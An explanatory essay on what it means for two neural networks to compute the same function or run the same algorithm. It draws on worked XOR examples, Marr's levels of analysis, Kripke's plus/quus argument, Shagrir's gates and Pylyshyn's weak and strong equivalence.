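# When Two Neural Networks Compute the Same Function: Input-Output Behaviour, Algorithms and the Choice of Input Domain

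## Functions, input domains, algorithms and Marr's three levels

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers using a large set of adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Language models and image classifiers are neural networks. Two networks compute the same function if they give the same output for every input in an agreed set. They run the same algorithm if they also reach those outputs through the same steps. Whether two networks compute the same function therefore depends on which inputs are in the set, and whether they run the same algorithm also depends on how finely the steps are described.

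Both kinds of sameness have practical uses. An engineer who replaces a large network with a smaller, cheaper copy mostly cares that the outputs stay the same. A researcher who hopes to explain the large network by studying the small one also needs both to reach those outputs by the same steps. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, are interested in the second use. Because analysing a large model takes too much computation, they look for ways to establish that a small one works the same way.

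### Functions as pairs and functions as rules

In mathematics, a function is a set of input-output pairs in which each input has exactly one output. Squaring on the whole numbers 1 to 3, for example, is the set {(1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9)}. The inputs make up the function's domain, and the set of pairs is its extension. The definition does not specify how the outputs are computed. Peter Lejeune Dirichlet proposed it in 1829, and according to Paul Taylor's textbook *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, people thought it far too general to be useful until about 1870.

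In *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion* (1941), the logician Alonzo Church defined a function as a rule for getting from a given thing (the argument) to another thing (the value). Its range of arguments is whatever the rule applies to. Church gave two accounts of when functions are the same. Functions in extension are the same if they have the same range of arguments and the same value for each argument. Functions in intension can differ even if they always yield the same results, because their rules differ in meaning. Church thought "difference in meaning" was vague but could be made exact in various ways, so he concluded that there are many notions of function in intension, some stricter than others.

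The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* compares x + 1 with (x + 2) − 1. The two expressions give the same value for every number, so they have the same extension, but they are different rules and so differ intensionally in Church's sense, which is the one that matters for programs. Philosophers of language use "intensional" for sameness of value in every possible world. By that standard the two expressions are intensionally the same, and the encyclopedia calls the finer distinction between them "hyperintensional". How fine a distinction one gets depends on the rules of identity one adopts. In the basic lambda-calculus, Church's notation for functions as rules, some expressions have the same pairs of arguments and values but cannot be converted into one another. Adding one rule, eta-conversion, makes the calculus extensional and removes this difference, as the Stanford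 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The λ-Calculus and Type Theory* explains.

Church's test for sameness in extension requires two functions to have the same range of arguments as well as the same value for each argument. Church compared the identity function, which returns any argument unchanged, with a function that does the same but applies only to functions. The two agree wherever both apply, but Church counted them as different functions because their ranges of arguments differ.

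### Restriction to a set of inputs

The restriction of a function f to a set D of inputs is the set of input-output pairs of f whose input lies in D. Two functions f and g are extensionally equivalent on D if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D, that is, if their restrictions to D are the same set of pairs. They are then also equivalent on every subset of D, but may differ on inputs outside D.

Exclusive or, XOR for short, makes this concrete. XOR takes two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. At least three familiar pieces of arithmetic do the job:

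- the polynomial a + b − 2ab
- the absolute difference |a − b|
- the remainder (a + b) mod 2, what is left of the sum after taking away as many 2s as possible

| Input (a, b) | Polynomial | Absolute difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.99, 0.99) | 0.0198 | 0 | 1.98 |

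The formulas give the same outputs when both inputs are 0 or 1. But each formula accepts any pair of numbers, and at (0.5, 0.5) they give three different answers. None of these answers is wrong, because XOR is defined only for inputs of 0 and 1.

On the whole square of inputs between 0 and 1, the polynomial exceeds the absolute difference by 2 × (the smaller input) × (1 − the larger input). This gap is zero along the edges of the square and positive everywhere inside, with a peak of 0.5 at the centre. The remainder matches the other two formulas along the two edges where one input is 0. Close to (1, 1), however, the sum falls just short of 2, so the remainder is nearly 2 while the other two formulas give values near 0. Moving one input a hundredth away from the tested point (1, 1) is enough to produce this disagreement. Whether the three formulas are the same function therefore depends on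 the choice of D.

### What a neural network computes, and at what grain

Networks are functions of this numerical kind. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write a network as a chain of layers, each of which takes the numbers the previous layer produced. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums them, adds a constant, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. A classifier's last layer usually produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the answer with the highest score is the chosen label. In a language model, the possible answers are the tokens (words or pieces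 of words) that could come next.

Two ReLU units suffice for XOR. Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce a network from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville that amounts to

ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1).

At (1, 1) this is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, and it comes out right on the other three inputs too. A second network with the same layout, two inputs, two hidden units and one output, is

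ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a),

which is just |a − b|. The two networks are extensionally equivalent on the four XOR inputs. At (0.5, 0.5) the textbook network gives 1 and the other gives 0.

Whether two networks have the same outputs also depends on the output grain, which is how finely the outputs are compared. If two networks choose between two answers and, on some input, one has logits (2, 0) and the other (5, 3), their logits differ but their probabilities are identical, about 88% to 12%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A third network with logits (0.1, 0) picks the same label at about 52% to 48%. Equal logits guarantee equal probabilities, and equal probabilities guarantee equal labels if ties are broken the same way, but the reverse does not hold in either case. Klabunde and colleagues similarly distinguish soft predictions (the scores or probabilities)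 from hard predictions (the label). The grain that matters depends on how the networks are used. If a chatbot draws its next word at random in proportion to the probabilities, two models that agree on every top choice can still write very different text.

The outputs of two networks can be compared entry by entry, because each score stands for the same answer in both. The internal units have no common order, so much of the survey covers measures that ignore reordering or rotation of the units. These measures would not work on outputs, because one that ignores order would count two networks as equivalent even when each is certain of a different answer.

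### Disagreement rates and the usual choices of domain

Exact equality on D is a strict demand, and networks trained separately seldom meet it on any large set. A weaker notion is the disagreement rate, the probability that two networks give different outputs on an input drawn from a stated distribution P:

disagreement rate = Pr(f(x) ≠ g(x)), with x drawn from P.

In practice, researchers estimate the disagreement rate by counting. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) fits classifiers to a network's internal states at two places and takes the fraction of held-out examples on which the two classifiers predict different classes. The paper also points out that this fraction is a squared distance. If each classifier's predictions form a table with one row per example, with a 1 in the column of the predicted class and 0s elsewhere, the two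 tables differ in exactly two entries for every disagreement. The sum of squared differences between the tables, divided by twice the number of examples, therefore equals this fraction.

The disagreement rate depends on both the distribution P and the grain of comparison, as the XOR formulas show. If P gives the four XOR inputs equal probability, every pair of formulas has a disagreement rate of 0. If P is instead uniform over the unit square, any two of the formulas disagree with probability 1 on raw numbers, because they agree only on lines, which have no area. When the comparison is between labels, with any output above 0.5 read as "yes", the polynomial and the absolute difference disagree on a quarter of the square, the polynomial and the remainder on three eighths, and the absolute difference and the remainder on five eighths.

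A low disagreement rate can also hide a total failure on the inputs that matter. Sun and Toneva study the task of deciding whether a list of ten integers, each from 1 to 10, contains every one of those integers exactly once. Of the ten billion such lists, 3,628,800 qualify. A network that always output "no" would therefore disagree with a perfect one on only about 0.04% of lists drawn uniformly at random, but on half of the lists in a test set where half qualify.

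Claims about networks usually rest on one of three domains, often without saying which:

- The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples came. Test sets normally come from it too, so a reported disagreement rate is most often a rate on this distribution.
- The deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs the network meets in use. It may drift away from the training distribution, and nobody can sample it in full beforehand.
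- The widest choice is every input the architecture accepts. For a classifier of small grey images, 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, that is 256 to the power 784, a number with 1,889 digits, and almost all of these images look like noise.

For language models, the third domain is infinite. Sun and Toneva define such a model as a function from all finite strings over an alphabet to one score per symbol, and a task as a subset S of those strings. A finding about how a model does a task therefore applies to the function restricted to S. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks may match on a given set merely because its inputs are easy, and that their differences tend to be larger on inputs unlike the training data.

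### Marr's three levels

Most of the literature borrows its vocabulary for discussing computational steps from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision. Marr (1982) explained the scheme with a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*.

The computational level describes what the device does and why. The register adds: it maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, (3, 4) to 7. The reason it adds and does not, say, multiply lies in what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. An item bought and returned should leave the customer where they started. Marr noted that these conditions together define addition, so the theory gives a reason for the function as well as naming it. (Philosophers still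 dispute whether this top level is anything more than an extension.)

At the algorithmic level, one chooses a representation for the inputs and outputs and a procedure for computing the outputs from the inputs. The number thirty-seven can be written as 37, 100101 or XXXVII. Decimal notation makes powers of 10 easy to recognise and powers of 2 hard to recognise, while binary does the reverse. With decimal digits, a cash register can add the rightmost column first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. Other procedures would also work, and some may be faster or more tolerant of small errors in the data.

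The last level, hardware implementation, concerns the physical device that runs the algorithm. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be running the same algorithm as the register, but on a brain instead of wires and transistors. Both implement it, in the general sense that they carry out the abstract computation. Marr also mentions a noughts-and-crosses algorithm that ran on a computer made of wooden Tinkertoy parts.

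The levels constrain each other only loosely. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) presented an earlier version with four levels and a different example, the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. It can be computed step by step with the fast Fourier transform on a digital machine, or all at once with a laser and photographic plates. The computation is the same, and the sensible method depends on the available equipment. Marr later acknowledged that the levels are not fully independent. *In Defense of the Approach*, a dialogue near the end of *Vision*, has an imagined critic ask what happens if neurons cannot easily carry out the best theory of a task but manage a cruder version of it. Marr replied that this had probably already happened with the perception of shape from shading.

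Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's three levels to language models. At the computational level, they start from the task that training optimises, which is predicting the next token. This differs from the task a user has in mind, and the difference affects the outputs. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 but 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. Letter counting would be a reasonable guess at the function GPT-4 computes, but it would give the wrong set of input-output pairs. Ku and colleagues place the network's weights and artificial neurons at the implementation level, rather than the chips that run them.

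Marr noted that behaviour alone can provide evidence about the algorithm, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or given too little information. Evidence of this kind led him and Tomaso Poggio to give up their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, though they kept the computational theory. The input (0.5, 0.5) similarly separates the XOR formulas, whose rules give different outputs when the domain is extended to include it.

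### One extension, different steps

Sometimes there is no larger domain to go to. Take two formulas of logic, in which a and b are true (1) or false (0):

- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | Result of both formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
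| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas give the same result on all four possible inputs, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. They differ in their intermediate values, shown in the middle of the table. The first formula computes "at least one" and "both", and the second computes "only a" and "only b".

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, makes the same point with 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1). The two expressions give the same result for every number, but the first is calculated by way of 2x and the second by way of x + 1. On the usual view, which Morrison goes on to criticise, a network implements one of these algorithms and not the other if it has an internal part that corresponds to that algorithm's intermediate value.

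The hidden layers of the two ReLU networks for XOR distinguish different pairs of inputs. In the |a − b| network, the hidden units compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), which on the four inputs equal "a AND NOT b" and "b AND NOT a". This network matches the second formula step for step, with addition as OR. Its hidden layer has the same state for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it doesn't distinguish "neither" from "both". The textbook network's hidden layer does distinguish them, but it has the same state for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it doesn't show which input was 1.

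The textbook network can be described as running the first formula. Its second hidden unit is exactly "a AND b", and its first unit takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, which looks like "a OR b" if any positive number counts as true. But the output is correct only because the first unit's value at (1, 1) is 2 rather than 1, so the network could equally be described as counting the ones and then subtracting a correction. Both descriptions fit the same weights but keep different amounts of detail. Researchers have since counted how many descriptions fit a single trained XOR network.

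Sun and Toneva face the same problem at a larger scale. They wrote six procedures for their list-checking task. Four sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10 or 10 to 1, and two rely on counting, since a list of ten with no repeats must contain all ten numbers. From these they built 600 networks, a hundred for each procedure, each at least 96% accurate. Whether sorting upwards and sorting downwards are one algorithm or two depends on the level of detail. For that reason, Sun and Toneva call what they compare an "interpretation" rather than an "algorithm", and an interpretation always comes with a chosen level of abstraction.

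## Philosophical arguments about which function a system computes

Determining which function a system computes can be as hard as determining its algorithm. A full record of a system's inputs and outputs may fit several functions, either because the functions differ only on inputs outside the record or because the same physical signals can stand for different things. Philosophers have argued about both possibilities, and they disagree about whether an account of the function at Marr's computational level should also explain why the system computes it.

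### Plus and quus

The best-known argument about inputs for which a system's behaviour has not been recorded is in the philosopher Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the book is the most widely discussed commentary on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule.

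Suppose a person has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, the person answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, quaddition, or "quus" for short:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Everything the person has done so far fits both functions. If the person meant quaddition and wants to keep using the word in the same way, the right answer is 5.

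Kripke called the suggestion wild but not logically impossible, and asked which fact about the person rules it out. The sceptic grants the person a perfect memory and full access to their own past behaviour and mental life, so the difficulty isn't a lack of evidence. Recalling a general instruction learned at school doesn't help either, because the sceptic can also give its words a deviant meaning.

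Kripke held that whatever fact makes a person mean addition rather than quaddition must fix the right extension, which for addition contains the triple (57, 68, 125) and not (57, 68, 5). It must also explain why the person is justified in answering 125. Philosophers still argue over the demand for justification, and some deny that meaning involves any "ought". The demand for the right extension is less controversial, and it applies to machines as well as people. Addition and quaddition give the same result when both numbers are below 57 and different results otherwise. A network trained only on pairs of numbers below 57 would therefore get the same examples whether its trainer had addition or quaddition in mind.

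### Dispositions and idealised competence

The most popular reply appeals to what the person would say as well as what they have said. On this view, someone who would answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57 means addition, even if nobody ever asks. Kripke answered that a person's dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are so long that the person would die before taking them in. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it agrees with addition on every pair the person could handle and gives 5 on the rest.

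Simon Blackburn objected that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that will never arise. A glass would be fragile on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Similarly, he argued, the answer a person would accept for a huge sum is the one they would reach by repeating their usual procedure enough times. Paul Boghossian replied that a glass could keep all its physical properties on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to do the largest sums. With such a brain the person would beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we would not conclude from this that they have the potential to become world champion.

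A related proposal builds the infinite function out of small tasks, such as adding two digits and carrying. Podlaskowski (2012), in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, notes that many people think this avoids the problem of finite dispositions, but raises doubts about it. One difficulty is that the person must repeat the steps, and "repeat for every column" gives the same answer as "repeat for the first billion columns" on every sum a person can finish. Information about the steps rules out many functions, including Kripke's original quaddition, but still leaves more than one.

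People are also disposed to make mistakes. The encyclopedia's example is Smith, who systematically forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine which function Smith means, then 28 is the correct answer for that function and Smith has made no mistake.

A natural remedy for both problems is to idealise, using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. The blog post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* describes competence as, roughly, an idealised capacity that ignores limits such as memory size, processing time, distraction and tiredness. Performance is what people actually do within those limits. On this approach, Smith is competent at addition, and the answer 28 is a performance error.

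Jared Warren (2020) developed a reply along these lines. On Warren's account, Jones means addition if Jones is stably disposed to answer with the sum in nearly all normal situations, meaning those in which Jones is clear-headed rather than drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals. The disposition is stable if the share of other answers tends to zero as the number of questions grows.

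The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Warren's test can't distinguish someone who means addition and answers correctly from someone who means some quus-like function but keeps mistakenly giving the sum. To exclude the second person, Warren would have to define normal situations as ones in which Jones means addition, or at least a function with the same extension. But that is what the account was supposed to explain.

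Idealising a system's behaviour therefore requires a choice of domain and a norm for telling correct outputs from errors, and a record of that behaviour supplies neither. For example, a circuit that stores numbers in eight binary digits can represent 0 to 255. Given 200 and 100, it drops the ninth digit of the sum, 300, and outputs 44. An engineer who says that the circuit adds whole numbers will call 44 an overflow error. Another may say that it adds modulo 256, with counting starting again at 0 after 255, and will call 44 correct. Both accept the same table of outputs for all 65,536 input pairs, but they disagree about which function the outputs ought to match.

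The engineers could settle their disagreement by restricting the domain. Ordinary addition and addition modulo 256 are the same function on the 32,896 pairs whose sum is at most 255, and they differ on all the remaining pairs, just under half of the total. Whether it is true that the circuit adds depends on what counts as an error, unless the domain is restricted to the pairs where the two functions agree.

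The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a similar choice for a computer that malfunctions while running a program for a function f. If a computation is whatever causal process takes place, then the computer correctly computed some other function g. Saying that it failed to compute f requires a view about what the computer is supposed to do. For an engineered device, an obvious candidate is what its designer intended. For a trained network, the training objective and the user's purpose may conflict, as they do when a language model trained to predict the next token gets a user's letter-counting question wrong.

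David Lewis proposed instead to choose between functions by how natural they are. He thought people were right to say that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and he called quadding "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian doubts that the idea of a natural property, which Lewis needed for laws of nature, extends to mathematical functions. Critics also point out that speakers don't work out what they mean by comparing the simplicity of hypotheses. This criticism has less force for networks, because researchers do have to infer what a network computes and often prefer the simpler hypothesis, though that hypothesis is still only a guess about untested inputs.

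With a trained network, though, researchers can often test a sceptic's proposed function by running the network on the disputed input, because it has a definite output for every input its architecture accepts. Kripke's argument still applies to claims that go beyond those inputs, such as the claim that a network with room for only three-digit numbers has learned addition in general. It also applies when researchers treat some outputs as errors, as they often do when they say that a language model adds.

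### One gate, two logical functions

The argument from encoding does not depend on untested inputs. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, presents Mark Sprevak's version, which concerns an electronic gate with two inputs, each at 0 or 5 volts. The gate outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading 5 V as 1 | Reading 0 V as 1 |
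|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5, 5 | 5 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

A gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise, is an AND gate if 5 volts means 1 and an OR gate if 0 volts means 1. Engineers usually use the lower voltage for 0, but nothing in the gate requires this. If v is the gate's function on voltages and r is the reading that turns a voltage into a digit, the logical function is r(v(r⁻¹(a), r⁻¹(b))), where r⁻¹ turns a digit back into a voltage. Changing r changes the logical function while v stays the same. The same applies to the XOR networks described earlier. If 0 stands for "true" and 1 for "false" in both the inputs and the output, a network for "exactly one" becomes a network for "both or neither".

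Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of computation. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir distinguishes two sources of it. One is how we interpret states as 0s and 1s, as in Sprevak's gate. The other is how we group physical conditions into states, which Shagrir uses for his main argument in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022).

Shagrir's gate distinguishes three voltage ranges: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). It outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

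| Inputs, in either order | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Grouping medium with low makes this an AND gate, and grouping medium with high makes it an OR gate. A higher voltage means 1 under both groupings, so that convention doesn't determine which function the gate computes. Shagrir also describes a second gate that is XOR under the first grouping and OR under the second. When the two gates receive the same inputs, they add binary digits under the first grouping, with the AND gate giving the carry and the XOR gate giving the last digit, so 1 and 1 produce 10, which is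 binary for 2. Under the second grouping both gates are OR gates, so 1 and 1 produce 11.

These examples support a much weaker claim than the one associated with Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that almost every physical system implements every computation. Shagrir uses the same ordinary voltages throughout, and each grouping respects the causal structure of the gate. But he maintains that for any machine made of logic gates, someone could build a device that implements both that machine and a different one of the same size.

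### Whether content settles the matter

Shagrir uses these gates to argue for the semantic view of computation, on which what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. A physical system may implement several abstract machines at once, and the one people count as its computation may vary with the setting. Something has to determine which machine counts, and it cannot be the voltages, because they are the same in every setting. Shagrir concludes that it is the content of the system's states. If low and medium voltages represent apples and high voltages represent oranges, the three-level gate is an AND gate. If low voltages represent apples and medium and high voltages represent oranges, it is an OR gate. Colours would work as well as fruit, because the grouping depends only on which states have the same content.

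To support the step about settings, Shagrir imagines a sensor that implements two machines, S1 and S2. At first the sensor uses S1 for a visual task. Someone then moves it to a place where it uses S2 for a hearing task. Shagrir argues that in the new setting, the sensor is computationally equivalent to another hearing sensor that implements only S2.

Defenders of the mechanistic account disagree. They explain computation by a system's organised components and the functions those components perform, without appeal to representation. Dewhurst accepts that a gate has no definite logical function until someone assigns content, but he denies that this function is part of its computational identity. He thinks the pattern of voltage changes is enough to settle that identity. A mirror-image gate, which outputs 5 volts unless both inputs are at 0, could also serve as an AND gate if its voltages were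 interpreted the right way, but anyone who found both gates in one machine could easily tell them apart.

A drawback of Dewhurst's account is that very similar devices no longer compute the same thing. A three-level adder and an ordinary two-level adder differ in their voltage patterns, so he counts them as computationally distinct even though both appear to add by the same algorithm. He admits that his argument, taken to its extreme, may imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent. To avoid this, he suggests letting experts in the field decide which physical properties are relevant.

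Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids part of this problem by ignoring the actual voltages and keeping only the pattern of transitions among three classes of state, so devices made of different materials can match. He accepts that a three-level device never matches a two-level one, because the three-level device can carry out more functions.

Shagrir replies by imagining a factory whose sensors all do their job by implementing S1. Someone then discovers that a few of them also implement other machines. Shagrir expects that people would still treat the sensors as equivalent. He adds that scientists regularly give computational explanations that leave out finer structure. For example, they explain how a machine adds by saying that it combines AND with XOR.

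Gualtiero Piccinini takes a position between the two. He agrees with Shagrir that a system can implement several computations and that its surroundings determine which one matters. But he thinks the relevant surroundings are functional, such as a keyboard and display or sensory receptors and muscles. *Computation without Representation* (Piccinini, 2008) likewise argues that functional properties identify computational states without reference to meaning. On this view, if the three-level gate drives an arm that moves only when the output is high, the gate is an AND gate.

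Shagrir responds that the same ambiguity can arise in the arm's movement. If a medium output produces a medium movement, for example, whether the gate is AND or OR depends on whether medium movement counts as movement. Considering a further effect, such as whether the arm reaches an apple, may only raise the same problem again, since medium movements might reach small apples. He allows that some wider functional description could resolve every case, but thinks nobody has yet provided one.

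On Curtis-Trudel's account, a physical system has exactly one computational identity relative to a given labelling scheme. This is usually enough for comparing the outputs of networks. Suppose two image classifiers always produce the same list of scores, but the third score stands for "cat" in one and "dog" in the other. They compute the same function from numbers to numbers but different functions from pictures to animal names. Comparing the scores entry by entry already assumes that both networks share a labelling.

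Nobody has assigned labels to the values inside a network, so the choice of labels is harder to avoid there. For example, the first hidden unit of the textbook XOR network is an OR unit if any positive value counts as true, but an AND unit if only 2 counts as true. This is the same ambiguity as in Shagrir's gate, and the network's outputs do not resolve it.

### What belongs to Marr's computational level

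Marr's computational level covers what a device computes and why. One common reading equates it with idealised competence. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) note in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that Marr himself compared his theories with Chomsky's notion of competence. The competence reading again raises the question of which outputs to treat as errors. Two other readings differ from each other on the meaning of "why".

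Frances Egan takes the computational level to specify the mathematical function a system computes. Her main example is Marr's theory of early vision, in which the retina blurs the image slightly and takes its second derivative, which measures how quickly the rate of change in brightness is changing. The places where the result crosses zero mark sharp changes in brightness. For Egan, it doesn't matter that the inputs represent light, because the filter belongs to a well-understood class of mathematical devices with no essential connection to light. She calls talk of what the filter's states represent a "gloss" that links the mathematics to the ability people want to explain. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan holds more generally that the same kind of mental state could have had a different content or none.

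Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, agree with Egan about the "what" but think she neglects the "why". Their example is the problem of matching the images from the two eyes. If each eye sees four marks, there are 16 possible pairings, but only four join marks from the same object. Marr and Poggio's solution was a pairing function in which each mark has at most one partner and disparity, the difference between a mark's positions in the two images, varies smoothly almost everywhere.

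The conditions work because, in our world, a point on a surface is in only one place at a time and most surfaces are smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. Shagrir and Bechtel argue that in a world of spiky objects, computing the same function would not match up the images. They give a similar account of the brain circuit that keeps track of eye position. It integrates signals for eye velocity, adding them up over time, and this is useful because position is the integral of velocity.

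Two networks can be trained on different tasks and still have equal outputs. Sun and Toneva's list-checking task gives an example. Suppose engineers train one network to say whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10, and another to say whether a list has no repeats, and both networks are always right. On lists of ten whole numbers from 1 to 10, the two questions always have the same answer, so the networks' outputs are equal.

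On Egan's reading, the two networks are the same at the computational level as long as the same interpretation of inputs and outputs applies to both. The training tasks matter only through their effect on the function. On Shagrir and Bechtel's reading, the networks share the "what" but may differ in the "why". One network's function is appropriate because someone needs to know that nothing is missing, and the other's because someone needs to know that nothing appears twice.

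Shagrir challenges Egan with the example of a gate wired to an arm. In the first arrangement, a high input voltage signals pressure on one side of the hand, and a high output signals pressure on at least one side. In the second, a low input voltage signals pressure on one side, and a low output signals pressure on both sides. The gate is the same in both arrangements, but the OR function explains the first arm's movements and the AND function explains the second's. Shagrir says that Egan has not yet explained what makes this difference if content plays no part.

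The two readings also suggest different input domains, and Egan's suggests a wide one. If the retina's filter has nothing essential to do with light, its function is also defined on arrays of numbers that no visible scene would produce. Two vision networks that agreed on every photograph but differed on random noise would then compute different functions. The wide domain also raises the quus problem again, because "integration" names a function with infinitely many possible inputs, while any brain or network handles only a limited range.

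On Shagrir and Bechtel's reading, the relevant environment is the one in which the system operates, which for a network corresponds to the deployment distribution. How the matching function behaves in a spiky world is irrelevant to why it works in this one. Training history has no special standing on this reading either. If a company uses both list-checking networks to look for missing items, the same "why" applies to both, whatever each was trained to do. If the company starts allowing numbers up to 12, the two original tasks have different correct answers for some lists. For example, a list containing 1 to 9 and 12 has no repeats but lacks 10.

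Finding the right domain can take empirical work. Shagrir and Bechtel reject Poggio's view that general knowledge of the physical world is enough for a computational theory. They draw on the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that people move while they look, so the input to vision is a changing pattern of light rather than a series of still images. They also point to research on memory, which for a long time relied on laboratory tasks such as learning lists of words. When Ulric Neisser and others studied realistic tasks, such as giving testimony in court, they found that people reconstruct events from pieces as they recall them, partly in response to the situation they are in.

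## Philosophical arguments about when two systems run the same algorithm

Two systems that compute the same function over the same inputs may still reach the outputs by different steps, as the two logical formulas for XOR do. Psychologists met this problem long before large neural networks existed, because they wanted to know how people think, and people's behaviour usually fits many possible procedures.

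### Weak and strong equivalence

In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used two standards for a model of human thought. A model is weakly equivalent to a person if it matches the person's input-output behaviour. It is strongly equivalent if it also produces that behaviour by the same algorithm. A pocket calculator that works in binary can be weakly equivalent to a child who adds in decimal columns and carries, but it isn't strongly equivalent to the child.

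Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, gives a more exact definition. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and their intermediate states pair off one to one in any system that could run both. Whenever one procedure moves from one state to another, the other must move between the corresponding states. Buller takes an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which a computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. It could be working out

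(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n,

or it could be working out the same product and then adding 2n − n. Flanagan thought that both should count as good explanations. Buller replied that they are incompatible, because the computer either doubles n along the way or does not. The example depends on the input domain too. The product is 0 for the inputs 1 to 5, so anyone who tried only those would conclude that the computer returns its input unchanged.

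Comparing outputs can't settle such a dispute, so Pylyshyn looked for other evidence. One kind is intermediate states, which researchers can sometimes observe. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud while solving problems and compared their partial solutions with those of a computer program. This method suits slow, deliberate tasks such as chess and crosswords, though people sometimes report what they think they were doing rather than what they did.

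Pylyshyn also relied on what he called relative complexity evidence. If one case needs more steps than another, it should take longer or cause more errors. In his main example, an experiment by Saul Sternberg (1966), people memorised a short list, saw a single item, and pressed a button to show whether it had been on the list. Each extra item on the list added about the same amount of time to the response, which suggests that people check the items one by one.

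If people searching a memorized list stopped as soon as they found the item, they would check (n + 1)/2 of the n items on average when the item is there and all n when it isn't. Each extra item should then add twice as much time when the item is missing as when it is there. Sternberg found that it added the same amount in both cases, which suggests that people go through the whole list even after finding the item. The two kinds of search give identical answers, so only the timing distinguishes them.

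Pylyshyn acknowledged that disagreements about this finding persisted. Timing shows how many steps a process has only if the same step takes about the same time whenever it occurs. Buller therefore argues that relative complexity evidence can favour one algorithm over another only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state, which many people who regard the mind as a computer deny. An ordinary layered neural network does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, so researchers can learn little about its algorithm from its response time, but they can read all its internal values directly.

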